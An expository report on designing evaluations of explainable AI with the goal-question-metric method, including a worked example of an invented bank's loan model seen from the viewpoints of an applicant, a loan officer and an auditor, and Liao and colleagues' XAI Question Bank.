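# Designing evaluations of explainable AI with the goal-question-metric method

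## The goal-question-metric method and the measurable parts of an explanation

The goal-question-metric method (GQM) is a procedure for deciding what to measure. Its users write down a goal, break it into questions, and collect only the measurements that help answer them. Software engineers developed it in the 1980s to find out whether programming techniques did what their inventors claimed. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, such as a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a program or an applicant whose loan a program has refused.

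XAI researchers have many techniques for producing explanations and many ways of scoring them, but no gold standard for choosing among the scores, as Speith and Langer noted in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023). GQM looks relevant because software measurement was once in a similar position. Explicit GQM models for XAI appear to be rare, apart from some quality models in software engineering, but reasoning of the same form is more common. For instance, *“Explanation” is Not a Technical Term* (2022) judges explanations by their intended use, their audience, and the capabilities of the system that constructs them. Intended use and audience come close to what GQM calls purpose and viewpoint.

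### Origins in software measurement

The Software Engineering Laboratory began monitoring software development at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1976. Zelkowitz (1984), in *Data collection and evaluation for experimental computer science research*, describes how the laboratory collected data and some of the difficulties of getting reliable data. Basili and Weiss (1982), in *A Methodology for Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data*, drew on the same laboratory and on work at the Naval Research Laboratory. They complained that hardly anyone had tested the many techniques for preventing software errors. Controlled experiments on large industrial systems cost too much, so they looked for a way to learn from real projects in progress.

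Their procedure has six steps. The researchers set the goals of the study, list questions of interest, define categories for the data, design and test a form, collect and check the data, and then analyse them. Programmers filled in a change report each time they altered the software, and the researchers interviewed them when a form looked wrong or incomplete. In the NASA data, skipping the checks could have introduced inaccuracies on the order of 50 per cent.

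Basili and Weiss learned from an earlier study why the goals have to come first. That study set out to characterise errors, and none of its goals covered changes made for reasons other than correcting an error, so nobody recorded them. During the analysis, the researchers wanted to know what fraction of the errors those changes had caused, but they lacked the data. Basili and Weiss use questions to connect goals, which people choose subjectively, to quantities that can be recorded on a form. They tried the procedure on five projects in two environments and report that it answered most of the questions of interest.

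*Quantitative Evaluation of Software Methodology* (Basili, 1985) widened this into a general scheme for evaluating development methods and tools, in which goals lead to quantifiable questions and the questions specify the metrics. *The Goal Question Metric Approach* (Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, 1994) gives a fuller account. It argues that measurement cannot start from the data, because software has too many observable characteristics, such as time, defects, complexity, lines of code and effort, and the characteristics themselves don't show which ones to use or how to interpret them. Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* adds that many metrics programmes failed because their objectives were poorly defined or did not exist.

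### Goals, questions and metrics

A GQM model has a goal at the conceptual level, questions at the operational level, and metrics at the quantitative level. In GQM, a metric is a defined procedure that yields a number or a category meant to answer a question. Metrics can be objective or subjective. An objective metric, such as the staff hours a task takes, depends only on the thing under study, while a subjective metric, such as the readability of a text, also depends on who is judging.

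*Technology Package for the Goal Question Metric Paradigm* (Differding, Hoisl and Lott, 1996) sets out a fixed template for the goal, with five slots: the object under study, the purpose, the quality focus, the viewpoint and the environment or context. It lists six purposes, which are characterisation, assessment, prediction, evaluation, control and improvement. A team that only wants to characterise a process needs no target value, but a team that wants to improve it needs a baseline.

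Basili and colleagues illustrate the method with change requests, which are requests to alter software already in use. Their goal, in the five-part form, is to analyse change request processing (object) for the purpose of improvement (purpose) with respect to timeliness (quality focus) from the viewpoint of the project manager (viewpoint) in the maintenance phase of a system (context). From this goal they derive six questions and eight metrics, two of which are used twice.

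| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| What is the current processing speed? | Average cycle time; standard deviation; percentage of cases beyond an upper limit |
| Do people actually perform the documented process? | Project manager's rating; percentage of exceptions found in reviews |
| How far does the actual time deviate from the estimate? | (Current average − estimated average) ÷ current average × 100; project manager's evaluation |
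| Is performance improving? | Current average ÷ baseline average × 100 |
| Is current performance satisfactory to the project manager? | Project manager's evaluation |
| Is performance visibly improving? | Current average ÷ baseline average × 100 |

The team defines the metrics from the top down and interprets the data from the bottom up. Suppose that a request used to take 15 days on average and now takes 12. The ratio is then 80. For the fourth question, this is evidence that processing has become faster, and for the goal, it is evidence that timeliness is improving. The ratio alone doesn't establish whether a fall of one fifth is enough. Basili and colleagues expect the organisation to interpret the data by schemes it has defined beforehand. The simplest such scheme is an interpretation rule, which is fixed before measuring and sets which results count as which answer. For example, the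 team might decide that any ratio below 90 counts as improvement and anything from 90 to 110 as no change.

The question in the last row of the table is whether performance is *visibly* improving, but the metric is the same ratio used to answer whether it is improving at all. A ratio can fall without anyone noticing, so someone would have to ask the people who are supposed to see the improvement whether they do. Even in the founding example, then, one metric is clearly linked to its question but does not quite answer it.

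Differding and colleagues add that a team may not invent goals and questions to fit metrics it already has. They also require the people whose viewpoint the goal names to be deeply involved in defining the goal and interpreting the results, because those people are the real experts on what the data mean.

Sources differ on whose point of view a goal should specify. The University of Maryland's *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm* gives the person who needs the information as its example. Differding and colleagues mean the group that will see and interpret the data, while *A Goal Question Metric Approach for Evaluating Security* (Kassou and Kjiri, 2013) refers to the people who measure the object. All three descriptions may fit a project manager watching her own team, but they refer to different people when the object is an explanation of a refused loan. The applicant needs the information, a researcher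 does the measuring, and a bank or a regulator may interpret the result. For explanations, the definition that works best is the person or role on whose behalf someone states the goal and does the measuring.

### What there is to measure in an explanation

Explanations of AI systems come in several types, and a measurement that suits one may not make sense for another. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. For a loan decision, it might show that a short employment history counted heavily against the applicant and her savings slightly in her favour. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a certain increase in income.

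Explanations also differ in scope. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, knowing what patterns a model contains in general. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that people need global interpretability for scientific understanding or to detect bias, and local interpretability for a justification of one decision.

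In the same paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by who takes part and what the task is. Their classification is the most widely used in the field.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and researchers look at outcomes such as whether the doctors catch more errors. The recommended comparison is with explanations written by humans. This evidence bears directly on whether the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive to collect.

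A human-grounded evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take the place of specialists. Participants may pick the better of two explanations. They may try to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, which tests simulatability, or how well a person can predict the model with the help of its explanations. Or they may see an input and an output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Later experimenters call such a simplified task a proxy task, although Doshi-Velez and Kim use that term for evaluations without people.

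Doshi-Velez and Kim call evaluations that consist of computation alone functionally grounded. The researcher picks a formal property as a stand-in for quality, such as the number of features a model uses, and shows that one method scores better on it than another. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model. This condition is easy to forget because researchers can run the computation without that validation. They also list the question of which stand-ins suit which real applications as an open problem.

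An evaluation can target any point in a chain that Speith and Langer describe. An explanation technique provides information, the information is supposed to bring about understanding, and the understanding is supposed to serve a wider aim, such as fairness, well-placed trust or better joint performance of person and machine.

At the level of information, a researcher can compute fidelity, also called faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what actually produced the model's output. An explanation with high fidelity may still leave out some of the factors, so completeness is a separate criterion. The researcher can also ask users whether the explanation is satisfying and detailed enough. Speith and Langer argue that a researcher cannot conclude from either result whether anyone now understands the system better.

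One measure of understanding is the size of the model, on the theory that small models are easier to grasp, but some large models are more comprehensible than smaller ones. Another is to ask people whether they understand, but people are not good judges of this, and follow-up questions sometimes reveal an illusion of understanding. Asking them factual questions about the system, such as which factors affect its outputs most, avoids relying on self-reports.

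One option is to measure the wider aims directly, since these are what people wanted. Speith and Langer accept that this may be enough where an aim is well specified and the system meets it. When the system fails, however, the result gives little indication of why. Success can also be misleading, because an explanation may raise trust by making an output look justified without adding to anyone's understanding, and such trust may be unwarranted. When they sorted existing evaluation methods by target, they found none for the wider aims that worked without human participants.

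The two classifications fit into different slots of the goal template. Speith and Langer's targets are candidates for the quality focus. Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation concern the context, meaning which people and which task. If the goal is only to "evaluate the explanations", both slots are empty, and two teams could report opposite results about the same system without either having made a mistake.

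### Measures, thresholds and construct validity

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between measures and metrics, which GQM vocabulary tends to conflate. A measure is a scale together with a way of placing things on it. A metric is a threshold on the scale that someone uses to make a decision; in the paper's words, "Metrics come from policy." For example, a surgeon who specialises in carpal tunnel syndrome and succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of operations may be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon with a 90 per cent success rate would be considered exceptional. Both are measured on the same scale but judged against different thresholds. The definition of a measure tells a researcher how to take measurements but not how to interpret them.

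Hoffman and colleagues use "measure" for what GQM calls a metric, and "metric" for something close to an interpretation rule. This report uses the GQM terms from here on. Their claim about policy still holds in those terms. In practice, a psychologist can build a scale for how well users understand a medical system, but the hospital or its regulator decides what score users need before the hospital may rely on them.

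Hoffman and colleagues' own work shows how easily researchers can relax a threshold. They built a questionnaire for explanation satisfaction and asked 35 practitioners at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. From the answers they computed an agreement score, which can range from −1 to +1. They cite a critical value of 0.50 for the average score, but they describe averages between 0.43 and 0.60 for different groups of raters as reasonably high agreement. They point to their relatively large sample, which is a fair consideration, but they name no lower threshold to replace 0.50. An interpretation rule written beforehand would have settled whether the averages below 0.50 were high enough.

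The questionnaire also illustrates construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures the property it is said to measure. Hoffman and colleagues stress that a valid instrument has to capture the different facets of a concept. As a further test, they had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of topics such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was only marginally significant with so few people. This is some evidence that the scale tracks satisfaction. But Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, so the scale could be a valid measure of that feeling without being a valid measure of understanding. Because validity depends on the property being measured, a team that uses a good questionnaire for a new question has to establish its validity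 again.

### Objections to GQM and the replies

GQM requires its users to write questions but gives them limited help in finding good ones. Kassou and Kjiri, who apply it to the security of software assembled from networked services, acknowledge that defining good questions is not easy and recommend the goal template as the remedy. The template is only a partial remedy, because two teams could specify the same goal by filling in all five slots identically and still ask quite different questions.

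Differding and colleagues describe a more helpful tool, the abstraction sheet, which is a one-page form for interviewing the people named in the viewpoint. It records what the quality focus means to them, what they believe its present level is, which factors influence it, and how. The claims about how factors influence it must be testable. If the focus is effort, for example, an interviewee might say that developers who know the application domain well will need less time for the requirements phase. Differding and colleagues add that if interviewees cannot state any present level, they conclude that the underlying idea of quality is unsuitable or entirely fictitious. XAI researchers' own methods of collecting users' questions can serve the same purpose as the sheet.

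Basili and colleagues later extended the method to GQM+Strategies, which links an organisation's goals to the strategies meant to achieve them, and those strategies to goals at the next level down, with a GQM model attached at each level. This documents the reason for each measurement goal. Organisations using the extension also write down the assumptions that connect the levels, for instance that more satisfied customers will buy more. For an explanation system, the matching assumption might be that users who understand the model will overrule it when they should. Writing this down gives evaluators a definite claim to test. The evidence for GQM+Strategies is limited, since most of the published case studies concern setting up the grid of goals and strategies, and maintaining it remains a topic for future work.

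A second worry is the number of metrics the method can require. The change-request example needs eight for one goal with one viewpoint, and an explanation usually has several viewpoints. Basili and Weiss faced this problem when they designed their form. They wanted detailed data that could answer many questions, but they also wanted programmers to spend as little time as possible supplying it, so they settled on a form that would fit on one piece of paper. Basili and colleagues let one metric answer several questions and advise using existing data where it is reliable. Using existing data is slightly in tension with the ban on fitting goals to metrics that a team already has, but the two are compatible if the question really came first. In XAI it is tempting to start with the metric, because a score that a computer can produce overnight is always easier to get than an experiment with doctors.

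The most important objection for explanations is about validity. GQM guarantees that every metric can be traced to a goal, but not that the metric captures what the question is about. Basili and Weiss gave an example, though they did not treat it as a difficulty. A researcher who wants to know how developers use a design document might record how they were using it when they discovered that it needed a change, and this may be the only aspect of its use that anyone can measure. The resulting data can be traced to the goal but leave out most of the document's use. Basili and Weiss also allow researchers to discard goals for which they can find no adequate measure. That is sensible for a study with a budget, but the finished GQM model may omit whatever was hardest to measure.

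Measures of users' understanding can also conflict. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting what it would do. Both tasks address the question of whether the user understands the system, but the goal-question-metric structure could not have shown which result to trust.

Defenders of GQM can reply that traceability makes validity easier to check. Differding and colleagues argue that an explicit rationale for each metric lets others assess whether the conclusions hold. Interpretation rules also help, because a team that must write down in advance which score would count as "users do not understand" will often discover that its members mean different things by understanding. This seems right, and it is a good reason to use GQM, but someone still has to look for the errors that the method makes easier to find.

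Working within the GQM tradition, Briand, Morasca and Basili observe in *An Operational Process for Goal-Driven Definition of Measures* (2002) that construct validity is key to an experiment and that few guidelines exist for securing it. Their procedure, GQM/MEDEA, replaces GQM's questions with hypotheses. The researcher first states how one attribute should relate to another, for example that larger programs take more effort to develop. The researcher then lists the mathematical properties that any measure of size should have, such as additivity, and checks that the chosen measure has them. Finally, the researcher tests the hypothesis on real data.

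Applied to explanations, the procedure would start from a statement like "people who understand this model predict its outputs better", and a measure of understanding that did not track prediction would be suspect. The hard middle step is deciding how a measure of understanding should behave. Software engineers have a fair idea of how a measure of size should behave when two programs are joined, but there is no comparable list of properties for understanding, and Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus even on what interpretability is. They also argue that people need explanations mainly where they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, as with safety or fairness. If they are right, the goals behind explanations will be among the harder ones to turn into questions with numerical answers.

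## A worked example of a refused loan seen from three viewpoints

Suppose a bank uses a model to score applications for personal loans. The bank, the model and their figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the published studies cited here are real.

The model uses an applicant's income, savings, debts, employment history, requested amount and postcode to recommend that the bank accept or refuse the loan application. A loan officer sees each recommendation alongside a feature attribution and makes the final decision. Each refused applicant gets a counterfactual explanation, such as a suggestion to ask for 2,000 less. An auditor gets a ranking of the six features by their average attribution over many decisions.

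Some lenders are legally required to explain refusals, but the bank still has to decide what its explanations should achieve and for whom. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a process close to GQM, in which a team first lists the audiences, then sets design goals for each, and then pairs the goals with metrics. The metrics are broad classes such as user satisfaction and fidelity, so the team would still have to write the questions that connect them to the goals.

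### What can the applicant change?

In the five-part goal template, the applicant's goal is to evaluate (purpose) the suggested changes (object) for their usefulness in getting a loan (quality focus) from the viewpoint of a refused applicant (viewpoint) in the bank's online application service (context).

The applicant wants to know what she can change to be accepted. That breaks into two questions: would the suggested change get her accepted, and could she make that change?

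The usual metric for the first question is validity. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines it as the proportion of people for whom the suggested change produces the desired output from the model:

validity = suggestions that flip the decision ÷ all suggestions

The bank generates one suggestion for each of 200 refused applicants and runs the altered applications through the model. The model accepts 184 of them, so validity is 92 per cent. The bank then asks the applicants whether they could make the changes, and 120 say they could.

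| | Applicant can make the change | Applicant cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change flips the decision | 110 | 74 | 184 |
| Change does not flip it | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Only 110 of the 200 applicants (55 per cent) received a suggestion that would work and that they could follow. The 92 per cent is the right figure for a developer who wants to know whether the explanation technique finds changes that would alter the model's decision, but it includes 74 people who could not carry out the suggested change. Ten others are arguably worse off, because they can do what the bank suggests but will be refused again.

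The bank has to count, person by person, how many suggestions are both valid and feasible. With 184 valid suggestions and 120 feasible ones, that number could be anything from 104 to 120.

Feasibility also needs a definition. *Fair Recourse for All* defines a change as actionable if it alters only features that the individual can change, and users can specify which ones those are. This definition doesn't limit how much a feature may change. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) looked for such limits by interviewing 41 people who imagined that a lender had refused them credit. The interviewers increased a suggested change step by step until the participant rejected it. One participant ruled out income rises of more than 20 per cent because they would require a new job. In the model of choice Choudhury and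 colleagues built from the interviews, a person rejects the whole suggestion if any one change exceeds their limit.

The bank can combine the two conditions. A suggestion is feasible for an applicant if every feature *j* that it alters is one she can change, and if

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ αⱼ

where xⱼ is the present value of the feature, x′ⱼ is the suggested value, and αⱼ is the largest change she says she could make. For a feature without a numerical scale, she can list the alternatives that are open to her. The metric for her overall question is then

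usable share = suggestions that are feasible and flip the decision ÷ all suggestions

Other researchers use the word "feasible" differently. *FACE* (2019) argued that a counterfactual may be impractical if no feasible path leads to it from the person's present situation, and it searches for paths through regions where the data are dense. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) measures feasibility as the logarithm of the probability density of the suggested profile within the desired class, which roughly indicates whether the profile resembles those of people the model accepts. A researcher can compute this without asking any applicant, but a common profile may still be out of reach. For example, many accepted applicants may have spent ten years with one employer, but someone who has spent two years there cannot reach ten this year.

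Suppose that, under the bank's interpretation rule, the suggestions are useful if at least 80 per cent of refused applicants receive one that is both valid and feasible. The result of 55 per cent is below that threshold. If the bank had applied the threshold to validity alone, it would have reported a success.

If the bank offers several suggestions, the applicant will also want to know whether they include the change she would choose. Researchers often assume that people prefer the smallest total change, with each feature scaled by its range, a measure called proximity. Choudhury and colleagues tested this in a pilot study by asking 20 crowd workers to choose between pairs of suggestions. The workers' choices matched proximity in 63.81 per cent of cases, compared with about half for random guessing. The 41 interviewees first made a series of choices from which the researchers estimated how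 hard each person found it to change each feature. In later scenarios, they chose the suggestion estimated to be easier for them 80.2 per cent of the time. All the refusals were imaginary, and real applicants might choose differently. Still, the results suggest that the bank should ask applicants how hard each change would be for them instead of assuming one scale for everybody.

Even the share of usable suggestions depends on a forecast. Applicants can be wrong about what they are able to do. The bank also tests each suggestion against its current model, and someone who needs a year to reduce her debts may face a different model when she reapplies.

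### When should the loan officer overrule the model?

The officer's goal is to analyse the feature attributions (object) for the purpose of improvement (purpose) with respect to the correctness of final decisions (quality focus) from the viewpoint of the loan officer (viewpoint) in the daily processing of applications (context). The bank compares officers who see only the recommendations (the baseline) with officers who also see the explanations.

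The officer wants to know when to overrule the model. The bank can ask whether officers notice when the model is wrong, whether they accept its decision when it is right, and whether they make more correct decisions than the model would alone.

Both groups decide the same 100 past applications. The model's recommendation is wrong in 20 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
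| Model errors caught (out of 20) | 8 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly overturned (out of 80) | 6 | 16 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 − 6 + 8 = 82 | 80 − 16 + 10 = 74 |

The model alone gets 80 decisions right. Officers get 82 right without explanations and 74 with them. A bank that asked only whether explanations help officers catch errors would see that officers catch 10 with explanations and 8 without, and would conclude that explanations help.

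Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general formula for decisions with two options:

final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

Officers rely on the model appropriately when they follow a right recommendation (correct adherence) or reject a wrong one (correct override). Without explanations, they did so in 82 cases, 74 by correct adherence and 8 by correct override. With explanations, they did so in 74 cases, 64 by correct adherence and 10 by correct override.

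When there are only two options, overruling the model improves accuracy if the officer is right more than half the time. Officers without explanations overruled it 14 times and were right in 8 cases, or 57 per cent. Officers with explanations overruled it 26 times and were right in 10, or 38 per cent. The second group therefore caught 2 more errors but also overturned 10 more correct recommendations. Choosing the 12 additional overrides at random would have produced about the same result, since 12 of the 86 recommendations that the first group let stand were wrong, and overturning 12 of those 86 at random would catch between one and two errors on average. The explanations made officers overrule the model more often but hardly helped them choose which recommendations to overrule.

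The bank's interpretation rule might be that the explanations support appropriate reliance if officers who see them make more correct decisions than both the model alone and officers without explanations. The result of 74 fails both comparisons. The bank should also report the caught errors and the wrongful overrides separately, because officers who behave very differently can get the same total. An officer who accepted every recommendation would score 80, and so would one who caught ten errors but wrongly overrode ten correct recommendations.

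*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists a simpler metric, the agreement fraction, which is the number of decisions that match the system's advice divided by all decisions. In the example it falls from 86 to 74 per cent. This metric is useful to someone who asks whether officers follow the model, but it doesn't show whether they were right to follow it.

Researchers disagree about how to define appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten judged the final decisions in roughly the way described above. Another ten used a definition from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), and the remaining two looked at how far the technology dominates the user.

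Schemmer and colleagues object that an officer who agrees with a correct recommendation may not have relied on it at all, since she might have decided the same way without it. They therefore ask people to decide once before the advice and once after it, and they count only the cases in which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

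relative self-reliance = refusals to follow wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

Asking officers for a judgement before they see the recommendation separates those whom the model misled from those who would have made the same mistake alone, but it makes the task less realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people may cling to their first guess. This bank's officers see the recommendation from the start, so the simpler count, which needs no first judgement, fits the context better.

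Schemmer and colleagues add the condition that reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. To apply it, the bank would also have to test officers without the model. If they got 85 of the 100 applications right by themselves, the 82 they got right with the model would no longer look like a success.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose the model is right in 95 of 100 applications of a certain kind and the officer sees nothing unusual in any of them. She should follow it every time, yet the usual definition would count five of those decisions as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They split the difference in performance into a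 loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. This is closer to what the officer asked, because it allows for errors that nobody could have spotted. But it requires estimates of how likely the model and the officer are to be right in each case, which a bank may find hard to obtain.

In published experiments, explanations more often lead people to accept advice than to reject it. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.59 to 38.87 per cent, a result at the edge of statistical significance, and left relative self-reliance roughly unchanged at about 70 per cent. Participants still did not do significantly better with the AI than alone, so they failed the performance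 condition. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were better at accepting correct advice than those who saw feature-based explanations, but worse at rejecting wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, so the small gain came from accepting more correct advice.

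Schoeffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that partly matches the invented pattern of more overrides of poor quality. People overrode an AI more often when its explanations highlighted gendered features, and less often when the explanations highlighted only features relevant to the task. Neither kind of explanation made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

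This evidence gives the bank reason for caution, but it is a weak basis for predictions about the bank's staff, because the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were laypeople or crowd workers. The bank's own test is also limited, because the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its past applications therefore give little information about whether the people it refused would have repaid.

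### Does postcode affect decisions?

The goal is to assess (purpose) the model's recommendations and the attribution ranking that explains them (object) with respect to the influence of postcode (quality focus), from the auditor's viewpoint (viewpoint), in a yearly review of lending (context). The auditor asks whether postcode affects decisions and whether other features act as proxies for it.

The bank first offers its attribution ranking, in which postcode comes last of the six features. The auditor then takes 1,000 applications, replaces each postcode with another one from a list fixed beforehand, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. The recommendation changes in 30 cases:

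postcode effect = decisions that change when only the postcode changes ÷ decisions tested = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

The two results are compatible. Suppose the model adds up points and accepts applicants who reach 600, and that postcode can shift a score by at most 5 points while income can shift it by 80. Postcode contributes little on average, so it ranks last. But for someone with 597 points, a different postcode can turn a refusal into an acceptance. The ranking may be entirely faithful to the model and still mislead the auditor, because it compares average contributions and she asked about decisions. Some feature has to come last in any ranking, so last place doesn't show that postcode is unimportant.

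This single-feature intervention answers her question better because it changes the feature she asked about and counts the outcome she cares about. The interpretation rule is that any count above zero means postcode affects decisions, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. How many affected decisions the bank may tolerate is a separate policy question.

The figure of 30 depends on the replacement postcodes. Because each applicant gets only one replacement, at least 30 decisions would change with some other postcode, and the true number may be higher. The swap can also create unlikely applicants, such as someone who pays a low rent in an expensive district, and the model may behave oddly on them. Tests that delete parts of an image to check an explanation raise a similar worry.

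A more serious limitation is that the intervention holds every other feature fixed, including any that carry the same information as postcode. Gomes and colleagues describe a hiring model that was more likely to reject women than equally qualified men. Removing gender from the inputs did not solve the problem, because the model used other variables and rejected graduates of women's colleges. In the loan model, the name of an employer might reveal where an applicant lives. If the bank deleted postcode from the inputs, the auditor would necessarily find 0 changes in 1,000 decisions, even if the model still treated the same neighbourhoods differently.

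The question about stand-ins therefore needs its own metric. The auditor could match applicants from different areas on the features that the bank may legitimately consider, such as income and debts, and compare their acceptance rates:

area gap = acceptance rate in area A − acceptance rate in area B, among matched applicants

She might decide beforehand to investigate any gap of more than two percentage points. A gap would not prove that the model uses a stand-in, since the matched applicants may differ in other ways that affect repayment. If she also matched applicants on their employer, and the employer was the stand-in, the gap would shrink or disappear. Someone therefore has to judge which features are legitimate, because this can't be determined from the data.

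### Why the results do not combine into one score

The main questions now have results, while the question about stand-ins still has only a metric and a rule.

| Goal | Question | Metric | Interpretation rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the usefulness of suggested changes for a refused applicant | What can I change to be accepted? | Suggestions that are feasible and flip the decision ÷ all suggestions | Useful if at least 80% | 55%: not useful enough |
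| Improve the correctness of final decisions for the loan officer | When should I overrule the model? | Correct adherence + correct overrides, per 100 decisions | Explanations help if the total exceeds both the model alone and officers without explanations | 74, against 80 and 82: they do not help |
| Assess the influence of postcode for the auditor | Does postcode affect decisions? | Decisions that change when only postcode changes ÷ decisions tested | Yes if above zero | 3%: yes |
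| Assess the influence of postcode for the auditor | Do other features stand in for postcode? | Gap in acceptance rates between areas among matched applicants | Investigate if above 2 percentage points | Not yet measured |

A manager may want a single figure for the quality of the explanations. She could average the share of suggestions that were usable (55 per cent), the share of decisions that were correct (74 per cent), and the share of decisions that the postcode swap left unchanged (97 per cent), which gives about 75 per cent.

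The average of 75 per cent does not answer anyone's question. The applicant cannot learn from it how likely she is to receive advice she can use, and the officer cannot tell from it that the explanations made decisions worse. Even the auditor may miss a serious problem. Suppose a second bank scores 80 per cent for usable suggestions, 74 for correct decisions and 72 for decisions unaffected by postcode. Its average is the same, although postcode alone changes 280 of its 1,000 decisions.

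Weighting the results differently would not help. We would have to decide how many usable suggestions make up for one decision that depends on postcode, and the people who gain from the suggestions may not be the people harmed by the use of postcode. *“Explanation” is Not a Technical Term* makes the related point that an explanation suited to one stakeholder's role is useless to another. A high score for the applicant's explanation therefore does not help the officer, who needs a different one.

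The manager must still decide whether to keep the system. She can do this without combining the results, for instance by requiring every result to pass before the bank releases the system. Where goals conflict, Gomes and colleagues suggest ranking the audiences by priority or looking for a compromise. In this example the goals hardly conflict, and the results need different repairs. The bank can limit its suggestions to changes that applicants say they can make, take the attributions off the officers' screens until it has better ones, and find out why the model includes postcode.

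## Collecting users' questions and matching them to evaluation criteria

In the loan example, the applicant's, officer's and auditor's questions were given. A team with a real system has to find out what people want to know, and GQM offers little help with this beyond the goal template and the interview sheet. Q. Vera Liao, a human-computer interaction researcher at IBM and later at Microsoft, has worked on this problem with several groups of co-authors. They do not use GQM by name, but they start from users' questions and work from there to explanation techniques and criteria for judging them.

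### The XAI Question Bank

The XAI Question Bank is a list of about 50 questions people might ask about an AI system. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up the first version from the technical literature. They grouped existing explanation methods by the form of explanation they show users, identified the questions each form could answer, and added questions about a model's training data, output and performance. They then used the list in interviews with 20 user-experience and design practitioners working on AI products at IBM.

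The practitioners picked a product whose users they knew well and listed the questions those users would ask. They went through cards with the prepared questions only after making this list, and discussed whether users asked them. The researchers found 170 user questions in the transcripts, of which 124 fitted the prepared categories. They dropped 22 of the other 46 because they did not apply to AI products in general, and condensed the remaining 24 into five new forms of question.

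The table gives the nine categories, with invented examples for the loan model and the main kinds of explanation that can answer them.

| Category | Example | Explanation that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What applications did the lender train the model on? | Facts about the training data |
| Output | What does a recommendation cover, and how should I use it? | Facts about the output |
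| Performance | What kinds of mistake does the model make? | Facts about accuracy and limitations |
| How | What is the model's overall logic? | Ranking of features for the whole model; simplified rules or decision tree |
| Why | Why did the model recommend refusing this applicant? | Feature attribution; similar cases with the same result |
| Why not | Why did it not recommend accepting her? | Counterfactual explanation |
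| What if | What would it recommend if she asked for 2,000 less? | Display of how the output changes with a feature |
| How to be that | What would have to change for the model to accept her? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How far could an accepted applicant's income fall before the model refused him? | Rules that guarantee the present output |

A further group, "Others", holds the new forms, such as how the system will change over time and what a technical term means.

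The difference between "why" and "why not" questions matters in practice. One practitioner working on a sales tool had tried LIME, a widely used method for computing feature attributions. LIME could identify an item's boot cut as the reason the item would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have changed the prediction, and the attribution did not show that.

Deriving questions from existing techniques fits poorly with GQM's rule against basing questions on what a team already has. The interviews were a partial safeguard, since more than a quarter of the questions fell outside the prepared categories. They also suggest that the number of people who ask a question is a poor guide to its value. Practitioners mentioned only three user questions about what-if scenarios or ways to get a different result, yet they could see uses for features that answer them. One practitioner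 thought that supply chain managers could try different scenarios before deciding.

### From a question to an explanation technique

A year later, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) presented a four-step procedure built around the Question Bank. Its main test case was a system that predicts which patients are at risk of adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay.

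1. **Collect questions.** Designers ask users what the AI would have to answer, why they would ask that, and what a good answer would look like. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions.
2. **Analyse them.** The team sorts the questions into categories, sets priorities, and separately summarises the reasons behind the questions. All nine participants asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance.
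3. **Match questions to techniques.** Designers and engineers use a guide much like the table above. For "why" they chose a ranking of the patient's risk factors, and for "how to be that" a method that finds the changes that would lower the predicted risk most.
4. **Design, evaluate and revise.** The team checks each version against the users' reasons, ideally with users present.

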